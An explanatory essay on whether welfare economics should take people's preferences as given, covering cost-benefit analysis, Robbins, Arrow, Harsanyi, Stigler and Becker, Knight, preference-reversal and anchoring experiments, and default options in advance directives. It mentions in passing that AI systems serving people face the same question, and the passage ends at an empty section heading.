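# Should human preferences be taken as given? Welfare economics, paternalism and the design of AI systems

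## What does it mean to take preferences as given?

Welfare economics is the branch of economics that judges whether a policy makes a society better or worse off. Under its usual test, a tax, a road or a new hospital counts as an improvement if it gives people more of what they already prefer. Economists applying this test do not ask whether people ought to have those preferences. They call this taking preferences as given.

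Some economists and philosophers criticise the practice of taking preferences as given. Behavioural economists, who bring psychological experiments into economics, have found that people often choose inconsistently. Other economists have gathered evidence that policies change what people want, which makes it odd to treat those wants as fixed when choosing a policy. Philosophers ask how people came to want what they do, and worry about people who learned to want little because few options were open to them. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face the same dispute, since a system meant to serve people needs some account of what they want, and using the system may change those wants.

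Much of the argument concerns the social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses policies to make a society better off. In practice, a finance ministry or a city council makes these choices.

### Rankings, and the numbers that record them

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that this ranking is subjective. "Ana prefers the bus to the car" is a claim about Ana and leaves open whether the bus is better. The options have to include everything that matters to the person. The economics chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out that hardly anyone prefers coffee to beer regardless of circumstances, because the preference differs between breakfast and a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn.

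Economists usually assume that a ranking is complete, so that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Both assumptions are idealisations. Many people, for example, could not say whether they would rather lose the pyramids or the giant panda. The standard defence of transitivity is a story about a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. After three swaps she has the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer. Beyond this kind of consistency, the theory sets no standard for tastes, so it allows any single preference, however odd.

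A utility function represents a person's ranking of her options by giving higher numbers to options she prefers and equal numbers to options she ranks equally. In symbols, u(X) > u(Y) exactly when she prefers X to Y. Only the order of the numbers matters. If Ana ranks cycling above the bus and the bus above driving, their utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 900, 14 and 2. Earlier economists used "utility" for a quantity of pleasure, but in the modern sense "Ana maximises her utility" means only that she ranks no available option above the one she chooses.

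Preference is also distinct from choice, although some economists have tried to define preference in terms of choice. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives Romeo as a counterexample. He could have eloped with Juliet, but he takes poison because he believes she is dead, not because he prefers death to eloping. A person's choices depend on her options and beliefs as well as her preferences.

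### A cycle lane with two residents

A city council is considering a cycle lane on a street where two people live. Ana cycles to work and would give up at most 30 euros a month to have the lane. Ben would lose the parking space outside his door, and he would need 20 euros a month to be as well off, by his own ranking, as he is now. A person's willingness to pay for a change is the most they would give up to have it, or, if they would need compensation, that amount with a minus sign. Ana's is therefore 30 euros a month and Ben's is minus 20. This example ignores the cost of painting the lane.

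A Pareto improvement is a change that someone prefers and nobody disprefers. The lane alone isn't one, because Ben would rather not have it. If Ana also paid Ben 25 euros a month, each of them would be 5 euros better off, and the lane and payment together would be a Pareto improvement. In cost-benefit analysis, the analyst adds up willingness to pay, finds 30 − 20 = +10, and recommends the lane whether or not Ana pays Ben anything. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks justified this in 1939 on the grounds that the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, calls these transfers fictional.

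A planner who wants to weigh Ana's gain against Ben's loss openly needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one score for each policy. The utilitarian rule adds them up, W = u(Ana) + u(Ben). This requires numbers that show more than the order of each person's preferences and that can be compared between people, and a ranking alone provides neither. The planner can use sums of money instead, but a review of criminal-justice policy that Manski draws on acknowledges that willingness to pay rises with income, so the method gives more weight to the rich. In the review's example, it would move police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one. The council could correct for this by giving poorer residents' money more weight. If Ben is poor and the council counts each of his euros twice, the sum becomes 30 − 40 = −10 and the lane fails. Neither resident's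 preferences have changed, so people can disagree about how much each person's money should count while still taking everyone's preferences as given.

The numbers 30 and 20 represent Ana's and Ben's preferences in the calculation. Ana's 30 means that she would rather have the lane and 29 euros less than keep the street as it is, but would rather keep the street as it is than have the lane and 31 euros less. The council treats these preferences as facts, like the width of the road. It doesn't ask whether Ana's love of cycling is sensible, or whether Ben values his parking space mainly because he has had it for twenty years. It also values the street with a lane by the preferences they hold *before* the lane exists. If Ben later took to cycling and came to value the lane at +10, the sum would be 40, and the council would have to decide whether to use his earlier or later preferences.

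### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who defends the council's silence about Ana's and Ben's tastes may have any of four claims in mind.

The factual claim is that policy does not alter preferences. If so, the lane will change the street but neither ranking. According to the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, traditional welfare economics assumes that people's economic environment does not influence their preferences. Stigler and Becker made a bold version of the claim in 1977, proposing that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people" and likening them to the Rocky Mountains. They argued that addiction, habit and the effects of advertising only look like changes of taste and can be explained by changes in prices and incomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists then largely dropped the subject of preference change, though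 it is doubtful that every case fits this explanation. Even defenders have to restrict the claim to fairly basic preferences. When a lawsuit settles, investors change how they rank one share against another because their beliefs about returns have changed, but they still want higher returns.

The methodological claim is that economists should trace what follows from people's wants and leave the origin of those wants to psychologists and others. This does not require assuming that wants never change. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* treats fixed preferences as a device for separating economists' questions from other questions about decisions, and does not treat a change of preference as irrational. But the chapter also notes that an economist who had nothing at all to say about where preferences come from could explain any choice only by reporting that the person preferred it.

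The evaluative claim, also called preference sovereignty (or consumer sovereignty for market goods), is that what is better for a person is what that person prefers. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2012) quotes a strict version from two economists, on which one policy is better for somebody exactly when that person would choose it. He rejects it even for informed and rational preferences. Hausman and McPherson (2009) had already given two reasons in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. People with false beliefs may prefer what is worse for them, and people's preferences are not always about their own interests. For example, part of Ana's 30 euros may express a wish for cleaner air after her death, which would hardly benefit her.

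One can reject the evaluative claim and still use cost-benefit analysis. Hausman and McPherson treat preferences as *evidence* of welfare, and as good evidence when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. This position is sound but limited, because it makes the method depend on facts that somebody has to check. Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, warns that if the measure differs from well-being, a policy can raise the measure while lowering well-being, and officials who watch only the measure will recommend it.

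The political claim is that no planner has the authority to choose people's wants. The council may be right that Ben would be happier without a car and still lack the authority to make him want to live without one.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other three. A reformer who has tried for years to improve public taste and concluded that nothing works might accept only the factual claim. She still thinks that economists should have studied the problem, that many people want what is bad for them, and that the state would be entitled to change those wants if it could. An economist might accept only the methodological claim. He thinks that schools and markets plainly shape what people want, that some of those wants harm people, and that governments may act on this, but that his training does not equip him to say anything about it.

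Von Weizsäcker accepts the evaluative claim, which he calls normative individualism, but drops the assumption that preferences are fixed and builds an economic theory of how they change. One can also accept the evaluative claim without the political one. The belief that Ben is better off when he gets what he prefers implies nothing about who may influence his preferences, so a planner who holds it could consistently teach Ben to want whatever the city can cheaply provide. Conversely, a liberal can grant that policy shapes people's wants, that economists ought to study how, and that some wants are bad for those who have them, and still deny any official the right to choose replacements.

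Because the two claims are separate, a survey showing that cycle lanes turn drivers into keen cyclists would count against the factual claim but not the political one. It might even make the political claim more pressing, because planners need a rule against choosing people's wants only if they can affect them.

### Four ways to change what Ben does

Suppose the council builds the lane and Ben, who works at the town hall, still drives there. He assigns a utility of 10 to a quick ride, 2 to a slow ride and 6 to the drive. He believes that the ride is quick one morning in four, so his expected utility from cycling is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, and he takes the car. These utilities have to represent more than the order of his preferences, because the sum weights them by probability. Economists derive such numbers from how people rank gambles. The council would like Ben to cycle.

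| What the council does | Cycling, as Ben sees it | Driving, as Ben sees it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | Drives |
| Changes his options, with a parking charge | 4 | 3 | Cycles |
| Changes his beliefs, with figures on journey times | 8 | 6 | Cycles |
| Steers his choice, with a new default on a form | 4 | 6 | Cycles |
| Changes his preferences, so that he enjoys slow rides | 7.75 | 6 | Cycles |

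The parking charge replaces "drive" with "drive and pay", an outcome that Ben already ranked lower. Ben learns from the journey times that the ride is quick on three mornings in four, which raises the expected value of cycling to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. He now ranks the bicycle above the car, and in everyday speech his preference has changed. But the values he gives the outcomes are still 10, 2 and 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a person buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes it prevents cavities. She stops buying it when she no longer believes this, though she wants healthy teeth throughout.

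To steer Ben towards cycling, the council changes the yearly staff travel form so that everyone gets a bicycle locker unless they tick a box for a parking permit. Ben leaves the box blank and ends up cycling. This is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without removing any options or greatly changing their price or the effort they require. On the standard theory it should fail, since Ben still values driving at 6 and cycling at 4, and ticking the box takes almost no effort. Economists ordinarily assume that how a choice is framed does not affect a person's ranking, an assumption that *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* calls "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization". If the default works, either Ben's choice does not match his ranking or he had no settled ranking of the two options to begin with.

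Preference shaping, the last row of the table, means changing what people want rather than what they can get or what they know. Suppose the council pays for a cycling club and months of sociable lunchtime outings, until Ben likes cycling for its own sake and a slow ride is worth 7 to him instead of 2. Cycling is now worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.75 to him, although he has learned no new facts and prices haven't changed. A follower of Stigler and Becker would try to put this case in a higher row, perhaps by saying that Ben's tastes are the same and practice has made cycling less effort. The factual claim is true only if some explanation of this kind is correct for every apparent change in tastes.

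Paternalism means steering or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. It can occur in more than one of the table's categories, because it depends on the planner's reason. A parking charge is paternalistic if the council imposes it to make Ben take exercise, but not if the council imposes it to protect his neighbours' lungs.

Real policies usually fall under more than one row. The lane changes Ben's options on the day it opens, and a few years of riding on it may change his tastes without anyone planning it. As long as his values stay at 10, 2 and 6, the council can use them to compare his position before and after. Once his value for a slow ride has risen from 2 to 7, there are two sets of values, and they give different answers about whether he is better off cycling on the old odds or driving. Von Weizsäcker (2005) describes the difficulty as evaluating an economic system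 with a measuring rod that changes along with the system.

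## Why did economists put preferences beyond the planner's reach?

The economists who made it normal to take preferences as given knew that people's wants change. Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, gave the practice its best-known statement in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He imagined a society of pleasure-seekers who become ascetics after listening to a preacher like Savonarola, the friar who turned fifteenth-century Florence against luxury. The rent of vineyards falls, and the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises. An economist can analyse the society with the same tools before and after, because the ascetics must divide their time between prayer and good works, just as the pleasure-seekers divided theirs between orgies and sleep.

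### From Robbins to Lerner

Robbins defined economics as the study of how people pursue their ends with scarce means that have alternative uses. He inferred that economics is "entirely neutral between ends". One of his colleagues had left prostitution and the medieval sale of indulgences out of the subject. Robbins included both because people paid for them with money they could have spent on something else.

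Robbins also criticised Sir Josiah Stamp, whose railway company had spared a sixteenth-century house in Birmingham that was in the way of new sidings. Stamp argued that attention to beauty would make the country richer in the long run. Robbins sympathised with the wish to protect old buildings but found the argument too convenient. People sometimes have to choose between bread and a lily, and he thought economics should make that choice explicit.

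Robbins made this methodological claim about economics as a science. According to Colander's *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, Robbins thought that applied policy belonged to "political economy" and must include value judgments, but later economists lost that part of his message. Mongin (2018) finds that Robbins's separation of economics from ethics clashed with the basic assumptions of the new welfare economics, the school of Kaldor and Hicks. A council that builds a cycle lane because residents will pay for it assumes that people ought to get what they prefer, and a science that is neutral between ends can't supply that assumption. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, calls this assumption an ethical prescription and quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who traced it to the "individualist philosophy of modern Western Civilization".

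William Hutt, an economist at the University of Cape Town, gave the prescription a political name, "consumers' sovereignty", in *Economists and the Public* (1936). He used the term for the power consumers have over producers when they buy or decline to buy.

Kenneth Arrow extended the idea from shoppers to citizens in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). He asked whether any rule could turn individuals' rankings, which he took as known, into a consistent ranking for society. Majority voting can't always do it. Suppose one voter ranks disarmament above cold war and cold war above hot war, a second ranks them cold war, hot war, disarmament, and a third ranks them hot war, disarmament, cold war. Majorities then prefer disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament.

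Arrow set five conditions for an acceptable rule and proved that no rule meets all of them. Three require that the rule work for a wide range of individual rankings, ignore options not on offer, and make nobody a dictator. He described the other two as citizens' sovereignty. The first is that if an option rises in people's rankings and nothing else changes, it must not fall in society's ranking. The second is that the rule must not be "imposed", meaning that society would rank some option at least as high as another however individuals ranked them.

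Arrow described his conditions as value judgments, and he said the same of any decision about which preferences should count. His analysis had no formal way to distinguish a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land from the same man's distaste for "heathenism in Central Africa". Most people would count the first and ignore the second, but doing so requires a moral view.

By the 1970s some economists were defending the practice of taking wants as fixed mainly as a way of organising work. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, quotes Milton Friedman's remark that it "is primarily a case of division of labor" between economists and psychologists. Abba Lerner applied the same division to himself in 1972. He wrote that as a social critic he might try to change people's desires, but as an economist he had to find ways of getting people what they wanted, however they had come to want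 it. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, complain that the division of labour became a "Robbins Principle", a ban on economists asking where preferences come from.

### Harsanyi's two exceptions

John Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist at Berkeley, made the evaluative claim explicitly. His "principle of preference autonomy", which De Vita quotes in *Individual Preferences and Social Justice*, is that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". But Harsanyi made two exceptions to taking those preferences as given.

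Harsanyi's first exception covers mistakes. He held that a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to choosing well. Ben drives to work because he underestimates his chances of a quick bike ride, so his informed preference is to cycle. The standard is still Ben's own, because the correction changes only his beliefs.

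Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. If 5 of the 20 euros that Ben wants in compensation for the cycle lane reflected resentment of cyclists, the council would count only 15. This exclusion does not depend on Ben being mistaken, since he could know all the facts and still prefer a street without happy cyclists. Harsanyi argued that moral concern for other people rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards Ben does not oblige anyone to help him hurt Ana. Harsanyi needed this exclusion to keep his sum from rewarding spite, and by Arrow's reasoning it is a value judgment about which preferences count.

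So Harsanyi, one of the axiom's main defenders, had already qualified it, and he kept working on the qualifications. His *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) has separate sections on informed preferences about drug addiction and on "spurious preferences". Other writers doubted that he could stop at informed preferences. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that the reasoning that took Harsanyi from actual to informed preferences leads on to happiness. Suppose Ana wants Ben to flourish, although his flourishing makes no difference to her own happiness. A planner who satisfies both their informed preferences counts Ben's welfare twice, once for him and once for her.

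### Can a change in price explain every change in taste?

Economists who want to avoid judging between old and new tastes can also deny that tastes changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that tastes are constant by redefining what preferences are about. In their theory, people want "commodities", such as music appreciation or euphoria, rather than market goods, such as concert tickets or heroin. They produce these commodities for themselves from market goods, time and skill. A commodity has no market price, but it has a shadow price, which is the person's cost of producing one more unit.

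Stigler and Becker took their main example from the economist Alfred Marshall, who had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they tend to want. Marshall put this down to a change in the listener's character or tastes. Stigler and Becker put it down to "consumption capital", a stock of skill and experience that grows with listening. Consumption capital makes each later hour of listening more productive. In simplified form, the shadow price of a unit of appreciation is

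price = w/m − A,

where w is the value of an hour of the listener's time, m is the number of units that an extra hour yields, and A is the value of the time that a unit of appreciation now will save her later.

Suppose Ana values her time at 12 euros an hour. As a beginner, she gets one unit of music appreciation from an hour's listening, and the experience will later save her time worth 2 euros, so a unit costs her 12/1 − 2 = 10 euros. Years later, an hour yields three units. She has fewer years left to use what she learns, so the saving is worth only 1 euro a unit, and a unit costs 12/3 − 1 = 3 euros. She now consumes more appreciation because it costs less, just as she would buy more cherries if their price fell. How she ranks combinations of appreciation and other goods hasn't changed.

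She won't necessarily spend longer listening. If she began with two units a week, they took her two hours. Five would now take her an hour and forty minutes, and nine would take three hours. Her listening time increases only if her consumption more than triples, so people are most likely to look "addicted" to music when their demand responds strongly to its shadow price.

Harmful addiction works in reverse, because each use of heroin reduces a person's capacity to get euphoria from the next. Suppose a dose at first yields one unit of euphoria and later only half a unit. Because each unit now takes two doses, the user cuts back from ten units a month to eight, which require sixteen doses. Heroin use has risen from ten doses a month to sixteen despite the drop in euphoria, with no change in tastes. Stigler and Becker added that someone who accurately foresaw all the consequences and took heroin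 anyway would have lower utility if somebody had prevented it. This makes a ban look harmful to the user, but only if the user's foresight was accurate. Concluding that the ban would make the user's life worse also requires accepting the evaluative claim.

Stigler and Becker treated advertising in the same way, disputing John Kenneth Galbraith's view that it creates wants. Suppose a buyer wants social distinction and believes a 40-euro scarf will bring her two units of it, at 20 euros each. After an advertising campaign she believes it will bring four, so the price per unit falls to 10 euros and she buys more scarves. Stigler and Becker allowed that such beliefs may be false, so in their account her tastes stay constant but her purchases may not serve them.

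### A description of people or a rule for economists?

The editor of the *American Economic Review*, which published the article, had reservations about it. Freedman (2016), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: George Stigler through Gary Becker's Eyes*, prints the editor's April 1976 letter to the two economists. The editor liked the paper and thought the section on advertising the most original. But the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not appear to generate "any conceptually refutable hypotheses", that is, predictions that an observation could in principle prove false.

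The letter was about a draft. In the published version, Stigler and Becker proposed telling beneficial addictions from harmful ones by estimating how strongly demand for a commodity responds to its price. They also predicted that taxes would reduce addicts' consumption much less when the addiction is harmful. These claims can be checked, but they do not settle whether tastes are constant, because an economist who believes that heroin changes people's tastes could also accept a low estimated response to price.

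Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis could not be proved directly, and they asked readers to choose between the two views of taste by seeing which produced more useful results. A good argument for trying theirs was that, as Robert Michael and Becker had pointed out in 1973, no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form. Without one, an economist can explain any behaviour by saying that tastes have changed. Jacobs replies that fixed preferences have the same problem. If the assumed preferences are complicated enough, they will fit any sequence of choices after the event, so whether preferences are stable becomes a matter of definition. He names human capital that nobody can observe as a prime example of what economists can add to make them fit.

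The article gives economists a useful rule, which is to look for a difference in incentives before explaining behaviour by a difference in tastes. Sometimes they find one. For example, when a country modernises, its young people usually change their habits more than its old people do. Stigler and Becker attribute this to incentives, whereas many observers attribute it to a greater attraction to novelty among the young. Older people have spent decades acquiring skills suited to the old conditions and have few years left in which to benefit from new ones. But the rule's usefulness is weak evidence that policy does not change preferences.

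Even if true, the theory would not help a planner much. A council chooses between concert halls and car parks, and Ana's ranking of those does change as she gains experience. If the city subsidised the concerts where she gained it, the city partly created her willingness to pay for a new hall. In principle, the council could judge both policies by her constant ranking of appreciation against other things, which would give it the fixed standard that von Weizsäcker found missing. But it would have to infer both that ranking and her unobservable stock of capital from the same few choices.

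### Four arguments for leaving wants alone

The best reasons for keeping planners away from people's preferences do not require that preferences stay constant.

Planners don't know most of what matters in other people's lives. The council knows how wide the street is but not what Ben's parking space does for him, while Ben knows this and acts on it. Purchases and prices reflect such knowledge. Robbins, following the economist Ludwig von Mises, argued that the rulers of a fully collectivised economy would lack this guidance and have to decide by their own valuations instead of those of consumers and producers. Planners' ignorance supports the political claim, since officials who know little about people's lives are likely to do badly at choosing their wants for them. It also gives a reason to treat preferences as evidence of welfare. But it does not support the evaluative claim, because if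 the council doesn't know what is good for Ben, there is something to know, and Ben could be wrong about it too. The argument is also weaker when officials know more than the people affected, as they may about lead in the water supply.

A second reason for restraint is that the state ought to be neutral between ways of life. Robbins's pleasure-seekers and ascetics could pay the same taxes and obey the same laws, and a government that tried to turn one group into the other would be treating some citizens' way of life as a mistake. Neutrality supports the political claim and, in Robbins's narrower scientific version, the methodological one. But it is hard to achieve. *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) contains the objection that an economist who ignores people's ends and concentrates on minimising cost has implicitly adopted the end of having as much wealth as possible, which ascetics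 do not share.

Power over wants also invites abuse, though this danger supports only the political claim. Officials who are allowed to change what people want can make almost any policy a success by teaching people to like it, and it is often easier to lower people's wants than to satisfy them. Arrow recalled that philosophers had used the idea of a social good independent of anyone's desires to justify rule by religious or secular elites, though he added that the idea need not lead to such rule. In *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, Boettke and Leeson read both Friedrich Hayek and Arrow as holding that replacing many wills with a single will is incompatible with a free society.

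Arrow's conditions offer little protection against a government that shapes its citizens' preferences. They govern how society's ranking responds to citizens' rankings but place no limit on how citizens came to hold those rankings. A government that drilled everyone into ranking its plan first, and then adopted the plan, would not violate Arrow's condition of citizens' sovereignty. Anyone worried about this abuse needs a further rule about shaping preferences.

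Finally, people do not agree on a standard for ranking wants. If the council says that Ben ought to love cycling, it has to explain why that would be better than loving driving, and people will give incompatible answers. Moral intuition is a poor guide. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi observed that most people raised in slave-holding or caste societies had claimed a clear intuition that those practices were justified. The lack of a standard supports the methodological claim and gives planners a practical reason to adopt the evaluative claim as a working rule. It does not show that the evaluative claim is true. People disagree about that claim too, and upbringing shapes preferences at least as much as it shapes intuitions.

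### Knight's objection that people want better wants

Frank Knight, who taught Stigler at the University of Chicago, had attacked the practice on different grounds in 1922, ten years before Robbins's essay. He thought economists had misdescribed what people want. He wrote that ordinary people chiefly want more and better wants, and care less about satisfying the ones they have. They try to cultivate their tastes and regard some of their desires as beneath them. A year later he added that a social order largely forms the wants it satisfies, and concluded that we should judge it more by the wants it generates and the character it produces than by how efficiently it serves existing wants.

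Knight's observation about individuals is a problem for the axiom even if we accept it. If Ana wishes she cared more for music and less for her phone, that wish is one of her preferences, so a planner who takes her preferences as given must take that wish as given too. Free music lessons for people who ask for them would respect it. The case for neutrality has little force against such lessons because Ana chose the direction herself, which gives the council a standard it lacked. The danger of abuse is also smaller when she can stop attending.

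Knight's proposal for judging a whole society is much more open to objection than his claim about Ana. Someone has to decide which wants and characters are better. Citizens disagree about this, and the officials who decide may be ignorant or self-serving. One can therefore accept his claim about Ana and still refuse to let a ministry judge citizens' desires.

Knight died in 1972, before Stigler and Becker published, so Emmett (2006) wrote a reply for him in *De gustibus est disputandum*, imitating his style. In Stigler and Becker's music example, a beginner who takes up concerts is making an investment. She already ranks appreciation against everything else in her life, so she can use that ranking to decide whether the early, tedious evenings are worth it. On Knight's view, she goes partly to find out what is worth wanting and to improve the ranking she started with.

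## If people choose inconsistently, may a planner correct their choices?

Knight and the economists he criticised agreed that Ana has a ranking of her options, but disagreed about whether she wants to improve it. Around 1970, psychologists began to report cases in which people seem to have no single ranking, because their answers change with features of the question that shouldn't matter. If Ana's answers change in this way, a planner has to judge which one to act on, whether the aim is to take her preferences as given or to correct her mistakes.

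### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, for average winnings of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, for average winnings of $3.94.

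The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot every time they had picked the safer bet. Overall, this kind of reversal made up 42.5 per cent of the answers. The opposite kind, picking the long shot but asking more for the safer bet, made up only 3 per cent, so carelessness is a poor explanation.

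A person with such preferences can be tricked in the same way as the stamp collector who pays for every swap. Suppose Ben values the long shot at $7 and the safer bet at $4, but would rather play the safer bet. A trader sells him the long shot for $7, lets him swap it for the safer bet, and buys that back for $4. Ben has lost $3 and has no bet. The trick works only if he will pay as much for the long shot as he would ask for it, and people usually won't. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked another group what they would pay for each bet, they found fewer reversals, though the kind they had predicted was still more common than the opposite kind.

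They also ran a small version with 14 students who played the bets for money. The experimenter reminded each student of his earlier answers and asked for a final, binding decision. Even so, students picked the safer bet and priced the long shot higher in 32 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent for the opposite reversal.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods had produced the effect. They designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to rule out explanations such as weak incentives, but the reversals persisted. Repeated trading does seem to help, since the reversals shrank in dollar terms when people set their prices in a series of auctions.

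Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced the effect mainly to people overpricing long shots. Because a price is an amount of money, people give more weight to the possible winnings when naming a price than when choosing. This is a problem for cost-benefit analysis, which relies on prices. If a council surveyed residents' willingness to pay for a project and also held a vote on it, the same residents could give opposite answers. If overpricing is the main cause, the vote may be the better guide.

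### Arbitrary numbers and ticked boxes

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment in which 55 business students were shown six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. One of those answers could lead to a real purchase. The 20% of students with the lowest numbers offered an average of $16 for the keyboard, while the 20% with the highest numbers offered $56. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and the arbitrary number an anchor.

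Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball. They agreed on which product was worth more but had little idea what either was worth in money. Ariely and colleagues inferred that a first, arbitrary answer becomes a precedent that people follow consistently. If they are right, someone who remembers paying $25 for an average wine will pay at least that for a better one, however she arrived at the first figure, so a planner can't treat consistent choices as proof of a settled preference.

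Lack of experience does not explain the result either. In a second experiment, students heard an unpleasant noise through headphones before saying how much they would need to be paid to hear it again, so they knew what they were pricing. Those first asked about a payment of 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40.

Other researchers have questioned how far anchoring extends to prices. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List retested some of the results and urged caution about striking first findings in general. The psychologists Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, on their blog Data Colada, that the retest had matched the original results. In a later, larger experiment, an obviously random price had no effect on how much people asked for a bottle of wine.

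The evidence for anchoring in general is stronger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 estimates and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is still large after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results. But that average covers many kinds of judgment, and the effect is weak or absent when people merely happen to see a number. The keyboard prices therefore show that anchoring can occur, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

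A third experiment concerned a far more serious choice. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), recruited 132 patients aged fifty or over with incurable lung and chest diseases. Each received a form for a real advance directive, the legal document that sets out what care doctors should give if the patient can no longer decide. Ninety-five completed and returned it. The forms all offered the same options, but one version had comfort care already ticked, another had life-extending care ticked, and the third had nothing ticked. Patients could cross out a ticked option and choose another.

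| Form | Chose comfort care, of those who returned a form | Chose comfort care, counting everyone assigned the form |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care ticked | 77% | 50% |
| Nothing ticked | 61% | 47% |
| Life-extending care ticked | 43% | 31% |

The last column counts patients who never returned a form as not having chosen comfort care, so it probably understates the effect. An investigator then telephoned the patients, explained the experiment, read their choices back and offered to change those choices. Of the 95 who had returned forms, two asked to reconsider. One changed only the person who would decide on his behalf, and the other never sent in a new form, so no patient is known to have switched to a different kind of care.

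This was a small trial in one hospital system, but later work supports it. In *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), a trial with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics, defaults again changed patients' choices, though not their clinical outcomes. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* finds the same pattern among Chinese cancer patients, with 32.6 per cent choosing comfort care when the form had it already ticked and 16.3 per cent when a similar form had nothing ticked.

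Many patients did have firm preferences. In the trial by Halpern and colleagues, 43 per cent chose comfort care when the alternative was already ticked on the form, and 23 per cent did not choose it when it was already ticked. If the groups were otherwise alike and nobody rejected an option just because it was ticked, about 43 patients in 100 would choose comfort care whichever option was ticked, 23 would not choose it in either case, and 34 would go along with the form.

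### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Whoever prints the form has to decide what to do about those 34. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made this the starting point of a policy they called libertarian paternalism, which they defended in works including *Preferences, Paternalism, and Liberty* (2006). They called it libertarian because its main tool, the nudge, takes no options away. In *Nudge* (2008), they said the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

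Their strongest argument is that someone has to design the choice. A cafeteria manager must put some food at the front of the counter, and a pension form must say what happens to people who leave it blank. In the advance-directive trial, even the form with nothing ticked listed comfort care first, and people tend to pick the first option on a list. But the argument covers only choices that someone has to design. It doesn't justify sending Ben letters about cycling, because the council could leave him alone.

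The test of people's own judgment works well when they have a goal and are failing to reach it. Suppose Ben wants the quickest journey to work and does not know that cycling is usually quicker than driving. If the council tells him, he will agree that it helped. The test also works when someone lacks self-control, though with more room for dispute. Suppose instead that Ben resolves every evening to cycle and drives every morning. A reminder at breakfast serves his evening judgment but not his morning one. Siding with his evening judgment seems reasonable if he also regrets driving once he gets to work.

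The 34 patients who would go along with either form choose comfort care if the hospital ticks it, and they keep that choice after hearing about the experiment. If the hospital ticks life extension, they choose and keep that. Halpern and colleagues asked patients two months later how satisfied they were with their care planning. Average scores were above 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups, with no significant differences between them. Both defaults pass the test because the patients' later judgment follows the default. The hospital can't appeal to their earlier judgment either, since they may never have had one.

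These answers are limited evidence because the patients rated the planning, not the care itself, and some may have let their choices stand because changing a legal form is tiresome. But those doubts don't help the hospital decide which box to tick. In a 2018 article on the test, Sunstein accepted that it leaves the planner with several options when people would be content with the results of more than one nudge, or when the nudge itself produces their later preferences.

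Sunstein and Thaler had earlier suggested some rules of thumb for choosing a default, one of which was to pick the option that the fewest people would reject. Among the American patients, 23 per cent rejected the comfort default and 43 per cent rejected the life-extension default in favour of comfort care, so the rule favours comfort. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, 67 per cent of the Chinese patients rejected the comfort default and 34 per cent rejected the life-extension default, so there the rule favours life extension. The rule spares the most people the trouble of crossing something out, but it does not show that patients who would accept either form are better off with the more popular one.

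### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

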